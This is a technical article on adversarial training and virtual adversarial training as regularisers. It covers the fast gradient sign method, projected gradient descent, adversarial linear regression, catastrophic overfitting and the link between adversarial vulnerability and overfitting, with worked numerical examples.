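# Adversarial training as a regulariser: virtual adversarial training and the link between adversarial vulnerability and overfitting

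## Overfitting, smoothness and adversarial examples

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as images, into classes. Adversarial training looks for the small change to each training input that most harms the classifier's prediction, then trains the classifier on the changed input. Researchers devised it as a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier get them wrong. It can also serve as a regulariser, which is anything added to training to lower the error on unseen data. Virtual adversarial training (VAT) extends the idea to unlabelled data by penalising changes in the classifier's own prediction.

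### Classifiers and overfitting

A probabilistic classifier takes an input $x$ and returns a probability $p(y|x)$ for each possible label $y$. For example, suppose each input is a point in the plane, $x = (x_1, x_2)$, labelled "cross" or "circle". The crosses fill a disc of radius one half around (−1, 0), and the circles fill a disc of the same size around (1, 0). The classifier computes a score $s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and turns it into a probability, $p(\text{circle}|x) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, so a positive score makes "circle" the more likely label. Training adjusts the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ to reduce a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, averaged over the training examples.

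The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. Here it is the straight line $s = 0$; for a neural network that classifies images, it is a curved surface in a space with one dimension per pixel. An example's margin is how far it lies on the correct side of the boundary, measured either in score or in input distance. Two classifiers can give an example the same margin in score but different margins in distance. For instance, classifier A, with weights (2, 0), and classifier B, with weights (2, 6), both give the circle at (1, 0) a score of 2 and so a probability of 88%. The distance to the boundary is the score divided by the length of the weight vector, which is 1 for A and 0.32 for B.

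Suppose the training sample has ten points that all happen to lie close to the horizontal axis. A and B both classify all ten correctly, so their training error is zero. A's boundary runs through the gap between the discs, but B's cuts through both discs. If new points are spread evenly over the discs, B misclassifies about one in eight of them, and this share is its test error. Overfitting means fitting peculiarities of the training sample, so that error on unseen data exceeds training error. Some risk of it always remains because, as *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) notes, a finite sample only approximates the full range of inputs that the classifier will receive.

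The usual remedy for overfitting is to minimise $E + \lambda\Omega$ instead of the training loss $E$ alone. The penalty $\Omega$ is large for functions that are expected to generalise poorly, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

### Smoothness as a prior

Choosing $\Omega$ means assuming which functions are likely. A common assumption is that small changes in the input should cause only small changes in the output. Miyato and colleagues justify this with physics, since most natural systems respond smoothly to what acts on them. For images, a more direct argument is that a change too small to see does not normally turn a picture of one thing into a picture of another. By this standard, B is the worse classifier even before any testing, because its score increases by 6.3 per unit of distance in the steepest direction, while A's increases by 2.

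A function can be too smooth. *A case for new neural network smoothness constraints* (Rosca, Weber and colleagues, 2020) points out that a constant function is perfectly smooth and useless. A constraint on the whole input space also restricts the function where there are no data. In the picture, the probability has to change somewhere between the discs, so the function should stay flat where the data lie and change in the gap.

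Weight decay adds the sum of the squared weights to the loss. In the two-class picture, this directly encourages smoothness because the weights are the slopes of the score, and the penalty is 40 for B and 4 for A. In a deep network the connection is much looser, because each layer can amplify what the previous layer passes on. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) computed an upper bound on the amplification in each of the eight learned layers of AlexNet, an image classifier. No bound exceeded 11, but their product is roughly 790,000. The network's true amplification may be far smaller, but modest weights do not guarantee that. Miyato and colleagues similarly object that in a highly nonlinear model, the user has little control over how a penalty on the weights affects the output. *Learning Smooth Neural Functions via Lipschitz Regularization*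 (2022) supports this for networks that represent shapes, reporting that weight decay gave less smooth functions than a penalty aimed at the slope itself.

Adding random noise to the training inputs acts on smoothness more directly. The linear case takes one line. Let the output be $w \cdot x$, the target $t$, and the noise $\xi$ independent in each coordinate with mean zero and variance $\eta^2$. Averaged over the noise, the squared error is

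$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\,(w\cdot(x+\xi) - t)^2 = (w\cdot x - t)^2 + \eta^2\sum_i w_i^2 .$$

The noise has turned into a penalty on the slopes. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, extended this to any network by expanding the output in powers of the noise. The first-order term averages to zero. The second-order term leaves the squared slopes plus an awkward expression in second derivatives, which can be negative. Bishop's observation was that the awkward part vanishes, to leading order, at the minimum of the total error, because there the network's output matches the average target at each input. What remains is

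$$\frac{\eta^2}{2}\int \sum_k\sum_i \left(\frac{\partial y_k}{\partial x_i}\right)^2 p(x)\,dx ,$$

where $y_k$ is the $k$-th output and $p(x)$ the density of the inputs. Penalties on squared derivatives bear the name of the mathematician Tikhonov. The equivalence holds for small noise and plentiful data. With the logarithmic loss that classifiers use, a similar result holds, except that each squared slope carries a weight of $1/(y_k(1-y_k))$.

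### Adversarial examples

Szegedy and colleagues found that networks with excellent test error can be far from smooth. For a given image, they searched for the smallest change that would make the network output a chosen wrong label, while keeping every pixel within its valid range. They succeeded for every network and every image they tried, often with changes that the eye can hardly detect. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) describes an adversarial example geometrically, as a nearby point on the other side of the decision boundary. The problem has persisted since 2013. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes an attack that makes a model that describes images in words mistake a military tank for an ambulance.

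The search that Szegedy and colleagues used was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)).$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ is the classifier's parameters, and the gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives how fast the loss rises as each input coordinate increases. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every coordinate with a nonzero slope moves by exactly $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. The perturbation radius $\epsilon$ is the largest size allowed for the change, measured here as the largest change to any single coordinate (the L-infinity norm). Other work uses ordinary straight-line length (the L2 norm).

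With $\epsilon = 0.3$, the step against classifier B moves the circle at (1, 0) to (0.7, −0.3). B's score falls from 2 to 1.4 − 1.8 = −0.4, which lowers the probability of "circle" from 88% to 40%, so B now classifies the point as a cross. The worst step of the same size against A lowers the score only to 1.4, which leaves the probability of "circle" at 80%.

Adversarial training puts such a step inside the training loop. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that later work has mostly adopted:

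$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

The inner maximisation is an attack on the current classifier, and the outer minimisation trains the classifier against that attack. For small $\epsilon$ the inner maximum amounts to the ordinary loss plus a penalty on its slope. The fast gradient sign method solves the inner problem in one step, treating the loss as linear. Projected gradient descent takes several smaller steps and, whenever a step leaves the permitted region, returns to the nearest point inside it. Neither method is certain to find the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues ran projected gradient descent from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses were similar. This is good evidence that other gradient-based attacks will not do much better, though it does not rule out a rare, isolated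 peak.

Researchers report both clean and robust accuracy for such classifiers. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unmodified test inputs, and robust accuracy is accuracy when an attacker may alter each input within the radius. In 2017 the best networks of Mądry and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 89% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

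### Why noise and weight decay miss the sensitive directions

The MNIST networks in which Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples were already regularised with weight decay. One of them, trained on half of the data, had a test error of 2%. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.06 per pixel raised this to 2.2%, while adversarial changes of about the same average size raised it to 100%. Stronger weight decay helped but reduced accuracy. In a plain linear classifier, very strong weight decay more than doubled the distortion an attacker needed, from 0.062 to 0.14, and raised the test error from 7.4% to 20%.

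Training on random noise gave little protection against adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked an MNIST network with the fast gradient sign method at $\epsilon = 0.25$, on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, and it misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. They then trained one network with $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ added at random to each pixel, and another with noise drawn uniformly from $[-\epsilon, \epsilon]$. Under the same kind of attack, these networks misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of the images, respectively. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, gave no significant protection either.

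Noise of variance $\eta^2$ in each of $d$ coordinates has a typical length of $\eta\sqrt{d}$. If that length is fixed at $\epsilon$, Bishop's formula gives an average squared change in the output of $\epsilon^2\|\nabla y\|^2/d$, whereas a step of the same length straight up the gradient gives a squared change of $\epsilon^2\|\nabla y\|^2$. Noise therefore does penalise the steep direction, but for an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, it does so only 1/784 as strongly as the gradient step.

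Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, reached the matching result for distances to the decision boundary. To change the predicted class, a perturbation in a random direction must be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as one in the worst direction, provided the boundary is not too curved. For the ImageNet photographs they used, that factor is about 400. Even an attacker restricted to a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions can change the class with a perturbation only about ten times as long as the smallest unrestricted one.

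A classifier can withstand almost all small perturbations and still have a few directions in which a tiny step changes its prediction. Miyato and colleagues concluded that, to correct this unevenness, regularisation should smooth the classifier in the directions where it is most sensitive rather than equally in all directions.

### Unlabelled data and a measure of change

Smoothness also gives a way to use unlabelled data. Semi-supervised learning uses a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, a common situation because labelling takes human effort. The unlabelled points help only under some assumption that links the inputs' positions to their labels. *Cluster Kernels for Semi-Supervised Learning* (Chapelle, Weston and Schölkopf, 2002) describes the one that most methods make, the cluster assumption: two points probably share a label if a path connects them that stays within regions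 dense with data. Equivalently, the decision boundary should run where data are sparse. The paper's example is the digits 0 and 1, since shapes halfway between them rarely occur.

In the two-class picture, the ten labelled points near the axis are not enough to choose between A and B. Adding a few hundred unlabelled points makes the two discs visible and shows that B's boundary cuts through both. Chapelle and colleagues built the assumption that boundaries lie in sparse regions into a classifier that had to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, using 40 labelled images and 1,960 unlabelled ones. Its test error was 14.9%, compared with 17.8% for a standard method that ignored the unlabelled images. Another method that favours boundaries in sparse regions had an error of 17.6%, so the gain depends on how the assumption is applied.

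To smooth a classifier at an unlabelled point one needs a measure of how much its prediction changes, and the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions $p$ and $q$ over the same labels it is

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)} ,$$

which is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. Classifier B gave the circle at (1, 0) the probabilities (0.88, 0.12), and (0.40, 0.60) after the adversarial step. With natural logarithms the divergence is 0.88 log(0.88/0.40) + 0.12 log(0.12/0.60) = 0.69 − 0.19 = 0.50. For A the same calculation gives 0.02. Order matters: swapping B's two distributions yields 0.65. The true label appears nowhere in the sum, which is why VAT can apply it to any input at all.

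Smoothing a model against the worst-case change may also improve its accuracy on ordinary inputs. Szegedy and colleagues found an early hint of this when they mixed adversarial examples into the training of a small MNIST network. Its test error fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% with weight decay alone, but only when they also perturbed the hidden layers.

The other question is whether adversarial vulnerability and overfitting have the same cause. Szegedy and colleagues doubted that overfitting fully explained adversarial examples, because some of theirs also fooled networks trained on different images. The question is still open. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists several explanations, including boundaries that pass too close to the data and a reliance on features that predict well but are easily disrupted. In the two-class picture, the answer depends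 on the shape of the clusters. If the circles fill their disc, B's nearby boundary makes it misclassify both ordinary test points and adversarial ones, and a single fix would correct both. If the discs are flattened onto the horizontal axis, B classifies every ordinary input correctly, but the step to (0.7, −0.3) still fools it.

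## The penalty that a worst-case perturbation adds to the loss

The adversarial training loss is the ordinary loss evaluated at the worst input within the radius. It has no separate term $\lambda\Omega$, but taking the maximum adds a penalty, which one can calculate exactly for linear models. For neural networks, the same calculation gives an approximation that works at small radii and can fail badly at larger ones.

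### Linear classifiers

Let the score be $s = w\cdot x + b$, and write the two labels as $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. The score margin is then $m = ys$, which is positive when the classifier is right, and the logistic loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the margin by $y\,w\cdot\delta$. Since the loss always falls as the margin grows, the worst perturbation is the one that lowers the margin most. It leaves a margin of

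$$m - \epsilon\|w\|_* , \qquad \text{where}\quad \|w\|_* = \max_{\|\delta\|\le 1} w\cdot\delta .$$

The dual norm $\|w\|_*$ is the largest dot product the weights can have with a perturbation of size one. If size is measured in the L-infinity norm, every coordinate can move by $\epsilon$ at once. The worst perturbation moves each coordinate against its weight, so the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights, the L1 norm. If size is measured in the L2 norm, the worst perturbation is parallel to the weight vector, and the dual norm is the L2 norm of the weights.

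For example, with weights $w = (3, -4)$, a worst-case perturbation of L-infinity radius 0.1 lowers a point's score margin by 0.7, because the L1 norm of the weights is 7. A margin of 2 falls to 1.3, and the loss rises from 0.127 to 0.241. With an L2 radius of 0.1, the reduction depends on the L2 norm of the weights, which is 5, so the margin falls to 1.5 and the loss rises to 0.201.

The earlier rule for the distance to the decision boundary extends to any norm if the dual norm replaces the weight vector's length, giving $m/\|w\|_*$. For the L-infinity attack above, this distance is 2/7, or about 0.29. Adversarial training therefore favours a large distance between the inputs and the boundary.

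The drop in margin can be very large when there are many inputs, because the L1 norm adds a contribution from every pixel while $\epsilon$ stays the same. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell threes from sevens in MNIST. It misclassified 1.6% of the clean images and 99% of the images after a perturbation of 0.25 per pixel.

### Comparison with weight decay

L1 weight decay adds $\lambda\|w\|_1$ to the loss. Adversarial training with an L-infinity radius of $\epsilon$ instead subtracts $\epsilon\|w\|_1$ from the margin inside the loss, as Goodfellow and colleagues observed. Its effect therefore depends on how well the classifier already does on each example. The table uses the weights $(3, -4)$, with $\epsilon$ and $\lambda$ both equal to 0.1.

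| Score margin | Clean loss | Adversarial loss | Increase | L1 weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 5.007 | 5.703 | 0.697 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 1.103 | 0.410 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.241 | 0.114 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.00009 | 0.00005 | 0.7 |

The two penalties are nearly equal on a badly misclassified example, where the logistic loss is almost linear. The adversarial penalty disappears when the model classifies an example confidently and correctly, because the loss is flat there.

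If every training point lies further than $\epsilon$ from the boundary, multiplying $w$ and $b$ by a large constant pushes the adversarial loss towards zero without moving the boundary. Adversarial training therefore constrains where the boundary runs, whereas weight decay always pulls the weights towards zero. If the classifier cannot fit the data well, however, the adversarial penalty does not fade and makes the underfitting worse.

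The difference was clear when Goodfellow and colleagues trained neural networks on MNIST. Adversarial training worked well with $\epsilon = 0.25$, but L1 weight decay on the first layer was too strong even with a coefficient of 0.0025, which left the training error above 5%. Smaller coefficients allowed the network to train but did not improve its test error. They attribute this to weight decay overestimating the damage an attacker can do. It treats each of the ten class scores as if the attacker could perturb it separately, although a single perturbation can rarely align with all ten weight vectors. The overestimate is even larger in a deep network.

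A penalty outside the loss does have an exact adversarial interpretation, but with a different attacker. A support vector machine is a linear classifier trained with the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1-m)$, usually with a penalty $c\|w\|_*$ on the weights. For training data that no linear classifier can separate, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) proved in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* that minimising the total hinge loss plus this penalty is equivalent to minimising the total hinge loss alone against an attacker who can perturb all the training examples by a total size of at most $c$.

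In the proof, the norm ends up outside the loss because at least one example is on the wrong side of the boundary, where the hinge loss is linear. An attacker who uses the whole budget on that example raises the total loss by exactly $c\|w\|_*$, and dividing the budget among several examples never raises it more. Adversarial training instead allows a perturbation of size $\epsilon$ on every example, including those where the loss is flat and the perturbation barely raises it.

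Xu and colleagues also used the equivalence to argue that these machines generalise because they are robust. They treat the test set as a perturbed copy of the training set. As both sets grow, almost every test point can be paired with a training point that has the same label and lies within any chosen distance, so a low worst-case loss around the training points implies a low loss on the test points. This link between robustness and test error is weak for images, because the proof divides the input space into small cells and needs many examples in each, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

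### Linear regression

In regression the model predicts a number $w\cdot x$ for a target $t$, with residual $r = t - w\cdot x$. A perturbation can shift the prediction by up to $\epsilon\|w\|_*$ in either direction, and the worst one shifts it away from the target. The squared loss becomes

$$(|r| + \epsilon\|w\|_*)^2 = r^2 + 2\epsilon|r|\,\|w\|_* + \epsilon^2\|w\|_*^2 .$$

With weights $(3, -4)$, a residual of 0.5 and an L-infinity radius of 0.1, the worst-case perturbation raises the loss from 0.25 to 1.44. Random noise added only a term in the squared weights, because positive and negative shifts cancelled on average. A worst-case perturbation always increases the size of the residual, so the cross term, $2\epsilon|r|\,\|w\|_*$, remains. This term gives adversarially trained regression some unusual properties.

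The first concerns models with more weights than training examples. Many weight vectors then interpolate the data, meaning that they fit every training target exactly. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, proved that the interpolating solution with the smallest dual norm minimises the adversarial loss if and only if the radius is positive and no larger than

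$$\bar\epsilon = \frac{1}{n\max_i|\hat\alpha_i|} .$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples, the rows of $X$ are the inputs, and $t$ is now the vector of all the targets. The vector $\hat\alpha$ maximises $\alpha\cdot t$ subject to $\|X^\top\alpha\| \le 1$. The proof requires the rows of $X$ to be linearly independent.

Their one-example case shows why there is a threshold. Let the target be 1 and the input $x$ have L2 length 1. The best weights have the form $w = ax$, and the square root of the adversarial loss is $|1-a| + \epsilon|a|$. Between $a = 0$ and $a = 1$ this is a straight line with slope $\epsilon - 1$. If $\epsilon$ is below 1, the minimum is at $a = 1$, an exact fit. If $\epsilon$ is above 1, the minimum jumps to $a = 0$, and the model predicts 0 for every input. Ridge regression, which adds $\lambda\|w\|_2^2$ to the squared error, gives $a = 1/(1+\lambda)$, which shrinks smoothly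 as $\lambda$ grows and is an exact fit only at $\lambda = 0$.

The same jump occurs with more data. In simulations with 60 examples and 200 features, the training error of adversarial training fell abruptly to zero at the predicted radius, whereas ridge regression and the lasso approached zero gradually. (The lasso adds $\lambda\|w\|_1$ to the squared error, which sets many weights to exactly zero.)

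With a small radius, such a model therefore still fits the noise in its training targets, and adversarial training only selects the exact fit with the smallest weights. Ribeiro and colleagues also bounded the prediction error under L-infinity adversarial training, but their bound needs a larger radius, which lies above the interpolation threshold when the noise is Gaussian and there is enough data. Their experiments on wheat genetics are consistent with this. With 1,000 features, well-tuned adversarial training and the lasso both had clearly lower test error than the interpolating solution with the smallest L1 norm, but the advantage mostly disappeared with many more features.

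At the other extreme, all the weights are zero once $\epsilon$ reaches $\|X^\top t\|/\|t\|_1$. Between the two extremes, adversarial training resembles the lasso if the radius is in L-infinity and ridge regression if it is in L2. Ribeiro and colleagues proved an exact equivalence under three conditions: the targets are positive, each input feature averages zero over the training set, and the weights are small enough that $\|w\|_* \le \min_i t_i/\|x_i\|$. The last condition ensures that no prediction exceeds its target. Every $|r|$ is then simply $r$, and because the inputs average zero, the average residual equals the average target $\bar t$. The adversarial loss becomes

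$$\frac1n\sum_i r_i^2 + 2\epsilon\,\bar t\,\|w\|_* + \epsilon^2\|w\|_*^2 ,$$

which is ordinary squared error plus an increasing function of the norm. Its solution is therefore also a lasso or ridge solution for some $\lambda$, although no formula gives $\lambda$ in terms of $\epsilon$. When the conditions fail, the equivalence still holds approximately if the inputs are distributed symmetrically around zero.

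*Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön, 2022) compares adversarial training with the lasso and ridge regression on records of 442 diabetes patients, with ten measurements each. The weights from L-infinity adversarial training closely followed those of the lasso as the perturbation radius changed. L2 adversarial training resembled ridge regression up to a radius of about 0.3, where all its weights collapsed to zero.

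The cross term has a practical advantage over the lasso. The right $\lambda$ for the lasso is proportional to the noise in the targets, which is usually unknown. In adversarial training, noisier targets produce larger residuals, and these strengthen the cross term automatically, so the right $\epsilon$ does not depend on the noise level. A variant called the square-root lasso shares this property. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, showed that both methods belong to one family, in which the attacker can perturb some examples more than others. If every example has the same limit, the result is adversarial training. If the limit applies only to the root mean square of the perturbation sizes, the attacker concentrates on the examples with the largest residuals, and the loss becomes

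$$\left(\sqrt{\tfrac1n\textstyle\sum_i r_i^2} + \epsilon\|w\|_*\right)^2 ,$$

which is the square-root lasso for L-infinity perturbations. As with support vector machines, pooling the budget moves the norm outside the sum over examples. Stefansson and colleagues proved that the error shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt n$ throughout the family, with a radius that does not depend on the noise level. This is the error in recovering the true function at the training inputs, so the theorem does not directly bound the error on new ones.

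Engineers also use "regularisation" for a method that stably recovers a signal, such as a scanner image, from noisy measurements and approaches the exact answer as the noise vanishes. Burger, Kabri and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Learning Based Regularization of Inverse Problems*, proved that adversarial training of a simple linear reconstruction method is a regularisation in this sense.

### How the penalty changes during training

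Because the cross term depends on the residuals, the penalty does not have a constant strength. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, worked out how it evolves for linear regression with an L2 radius, Gaussian inputs of high dimension, and a fresh example at every training step. Let $\rho$ be the root-mean-square residual. For a Gaussian residual the average of $|r|$ is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\rho$, or about $0.80\rho$, so half the average adversarial loss is

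$$\tfrac12\rho^2 + 0.80\,\epsilon\rho\|w\| + \tfrac12\epsilon^2\|w\|^2 .$$

The gradient of this expression is a multiple of the ordinary gradient plus a multiple of $w$, just as in ridge regression. Only the ratio $q = \|w\|/\rho$ determines the two multiples. If $\gamma$ is the learning rate, training behaves as though the learning rate and ridge strength were

$$\gamma_{\text{eff}} = \gamma\,(1 + 0.80\,\epsilon q), \qquad \lambda_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\epsilon^2 + 0.80\,\epsilon/q}{1 + 0.80\,\epsilon q} .$$

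Suppose $\epsilon = 0.1$ and training starts from small weights and large residuals, with $q = 0.1$. The ridge strength is then 0.80 and the learning rate is almost unchanged. If the fit improves until $q = 10$, the ridge strength falls to 0.010 and the effective learning rate rises to 1.8 times the nominal rate. The penalty therefore weakens as the fit improves, much as it does for a classifier.

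If $q$ settles at some value, the weights converge to the ridge solution for the corresponding $\lambda_{\text{eff}}$. This solution strongly shrinks the weights along directions in which the inputs vary little and barely changes the others. Sabelli also proved that no constant learning rate guarantees that the weights keep moving closer to the optimum, although one does for ordinary least squares without noise. These results describe linear models with Gaussian data, and the proof does not extend them to deep networks.

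### Neural networks

A neural network has no single weight vector, but near any input its loss is approximately linear. To first order, a perturbation changes the loss by $\nabla_xL\cdot\delta$, so the argument for linear classifiers applies with the input gradient in place of the weights:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \epsilon\|\nabla_xL(x)\|_* .$$

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) explain this result and its history in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. Training on an equal mixture of clean and perturbed inputs halves the weight of the penalty to $\epsilon/2$. For an L2 radius, the penalty amounts to double backpropagation, a regulariser that Drucker and LeCun proposed in 1991 to improve generalisation. Research on overfitting and research on security had therefore arrived at the same term. VAT needs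 the second-order term in the expansion, because its divergence has zero gradient at the unperturbed input.

This penalty grows with image size. Standard initialisation gives the weights of a unit with $d$ inputs a typical size of $1/\sqrt d$, so their absolute values add up to about $\sqrt d$. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that, at initialisation, the L1 norm of the input gradient also grows as $\sqrt d$ for most common architectures. In their experiments, this growth persisted after training but weakened under strong regularisation. Training applies the penalty only at the training images, and they found much larger gradients on test images.

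In the logistic example, the first-order approximation underestimates the worst-case loss, and the error grows with the radius. Apart from its sign, the input gradient of the logistic loss is the weight vector multiplied by the probability of the wrong label. For the point with margin 2, that probability is 0.119, so the L1 norm of the gradient is 0.119 × 7 = 0.834. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the predicted loss is 0.127 + 0.083 = 0.210, while the exact loss is 0.241. The estimate is too low because the loss curves upwards as the margin falls, and including the second-order term raises the estimate to 0.236. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the first-order estimate is 0.54 and the exact loss is 1.70.

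More seriously, training can shrink the gradient without making the classifier more robust. With $\epsilon = 0.3$, the attack lowers the same point's margin from 2 to −0.1, so the classifier gets it wrong. Multiplying all the weights and the bias by ten does not move the boundary, and the attack still succeeds. But the unperturbed margin is now 20, where the loss is so flat that the gradient penalty is about 0.00000004, while the exact adversarial loss is 1.31. *L 1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense* (2019) relates this weakness to the earlier finding that penalising the loss gradient has little effect where classification is already good, and penalises the gradients of the network's outputs instead.

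In a real network, curvature comes from the layers as well as from the loss. Many networks use rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Such a network is exactly linear, apart from a constant, until a perturbation is large enough to switch some units on or off. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Johnson and Rim, 2026) built a penalty from the local linear description of an MNIST network. Training with this penalty took 8.7 times less computation than adversarial training with 40 attack steps, and the resulting networks were equally robust to L2 perturbations of up to 1.2% of the image's L2 norm. For larger perturbations, 40-step training produced more robust networks.

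### When training defeats only its own attack

The experiments of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that the first-order term usually dominates. It may stop dominating when training relies on it, because a network can lower its loss by becoming more curved. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) observed this in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 against the fast gradient sign method, with a radius of 8/255 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, and measured its accuracy on test images throughout training. At first, accuracy was 43.5% under this single-step attack and 40.1% under projected gradient descent. Around the 23rd pass through the data, it jumped to 86.7% under the single-step attack and fell to zero under projected gradient descent.

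The single step finds the worst perturbation if the gradient is the same everywhere within the radius. To test whether this condition held, Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared the gradient at each image with the gradient at a random point nearby. The directions of the two gradients diverged when the collapse occurred. The loss surface had curved so that the single step from the original image no longer caused a misclassification, while other points within the radius remained easy to misclassify. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) also reports that the collapse coincides with a loss of local linearity.

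Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting, but it differs from ordinary overfitting. The network's 86.7% accuracy was on unseen images, so it had learned a general way to defeat one particular attack rather than merely memorising the training set.

Starting the attack from a random point helps. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found evidence that it does so by shortening the average perturbation, since the linear approximation is better over short distances. This is simpler than the earlier explanation that a random start makes the perturbations more varied. Without a random start, reducing the step from 8/255 to 7/255 raised robust accuracy from 36.4% to 45.4%, about the same as the 45.6% achieved with a random start. All three figures come from stopping training before any collapse. Neither change solves the problem at larger radii, and training with a random start still collapsed at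 10/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's own remedy adds a penalty when gradients within the radius point in different directions, which keeps the loss close enough to linear for the single step to work. Researchers were still proposing new methods in 2026, when *SORA* listed random noise and adaptive step sizes among the existing remedies.

### First evidence of lower test error

Goodfellow and colleagues provided early evidence that the penalty can lower the error on ordinary inputs, which nothing above establishes. They trained a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, on MNIST without using information about which pixels were neighbours. The network already used dropout as a regulariser. The adversarial version gave equal weight to the loss on clean inputs and the loss after a single gradient-sign step with $\epsilon = 0.25$.

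Adversarial training reduced the test error on MNIST from 0.94% to 0.84%, a difference of ten images out of 10,000, which could easily be chance. The second experiment was more convincing. Goodfellow and colleagues enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer. Without adversarial training, the larger network overfit slightly and its error rose to 1.14%. With adversarial training, its error averaged 0.782% over five runs, four at 0.77% and one at 0.83%. The larger network now did better than the smaller one, as one would expect if adversarial training acts as a regulariser. However, part of the gain may come from stopping training at a different point, since they chose the number of passes by the error on adversarial validation images. The result was also statistically indistinguishable from the 0.79% already achieved by a different method.

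The network also became more robust. Its error under the gradient-sign attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Since training used the same single-step attack, the drop could reflect the kind of failure that Andriushchenko and Flammarion later described. That is less likely because adversarial examples built against the original network, whose gradients the new training had not distorted, fooled the new network only 19.6% of the time. Neither test used a multi-step attack.

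These gains came from perturbing the pixels alone, whereas Szegedy and colleagues had needed to perturb the hidden layers as well. Goodfellow and colleagues found hidden perturbations less useful in their networks, and suggest this is because nothing limits the size of the hidden activations in a maxout network. Training can make the activations so large that a perturbation of fixed size no longer matters. It can't do the same to the pixels because their range is fixed.

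## How virtual adversarial training works, step by step

The inner maximisation of adversarial training needs a label, so it can't be used on unlabelled points. VAT uses the model's current prediction in place of the label, finds the small perturbation of the input that changes this prediction most, and trains the model so that the perturbation changes the prediction less.

### The loss

Miyato and colleagues define the local distributional smoothness (LDS) at an input $x$ as

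$$\text{LDS}(x,\theta) = \text{KL}\big(p(y|x,\hat\theta)\,\|\,p(y|x+r_{\text{vadv}},\theta)\big),$$

$$r_{\text{vadv}} = \arg\max_{\|r\|_2\le\epsilon}\; \text{KL}\big(p(y|x,\hat\theta)\,\|\,p(y|x+r,\hat\theta)\big).$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the parameters being trained and $\hat\theta$ their current values, treated as constants. The vector $r_{\text{vadv}}$ is the virtual adversarial perturbation, called "virtual" because the model's prediction at $x$ replaces the true label. LDS is a loss, so despite its name, a lower value means a smoother model.

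The full objective adds the average LDS to the ordinary loss:

$$\ell(\theta) + \frac{\alpha}{N_l+N_u}\sum_{x}\text{LDS}(x,\theta).$$

The first term is the negative log-likelihood of the labelled examples. The sum runs over all $N_l$ labelled and $N_u$ unlabelled inputs, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. Without the first term, a useless model that gives every input the same prediction would minimise the objective, because its LDS is zero everywhere.

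*Small Data Challenges in Big Data Era* (Qi and Luo, 2019) classifies VAT as a teacher–student method, in which one model's predictions serve as targets for another. VAT uses one network for both roles. The network's prediction on the clean input is the target, and training moves its prediction on the perturbed input towards that target.

*Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method. It defines LDS with the opposite sign, as minus the divergence, so a higher value means a smoother model, and training maximises the log-likelihood plus $\lambda$ times the LDS. The 2017 paper renames the weight $\alpha$ and allows divergences other than KL, although all its experiments use KL. It also includes the fixed target $p(y|x,\hat\theta)$ in the definition of LDS, whereas the 2015 paper fixed the target only when computing the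 gradient, a change that improved results.

### Why the first-order step fails

The fast gradient sign method works because the loss for a label normally has a nonzero gradient at the unperturbed input $x$. But the divergence $D(r)$ between the predictions at $x$ and at $x+r$ is zero at $r=0$ and never negative, so $r=0$ is a minimum and the gradient there is zero.

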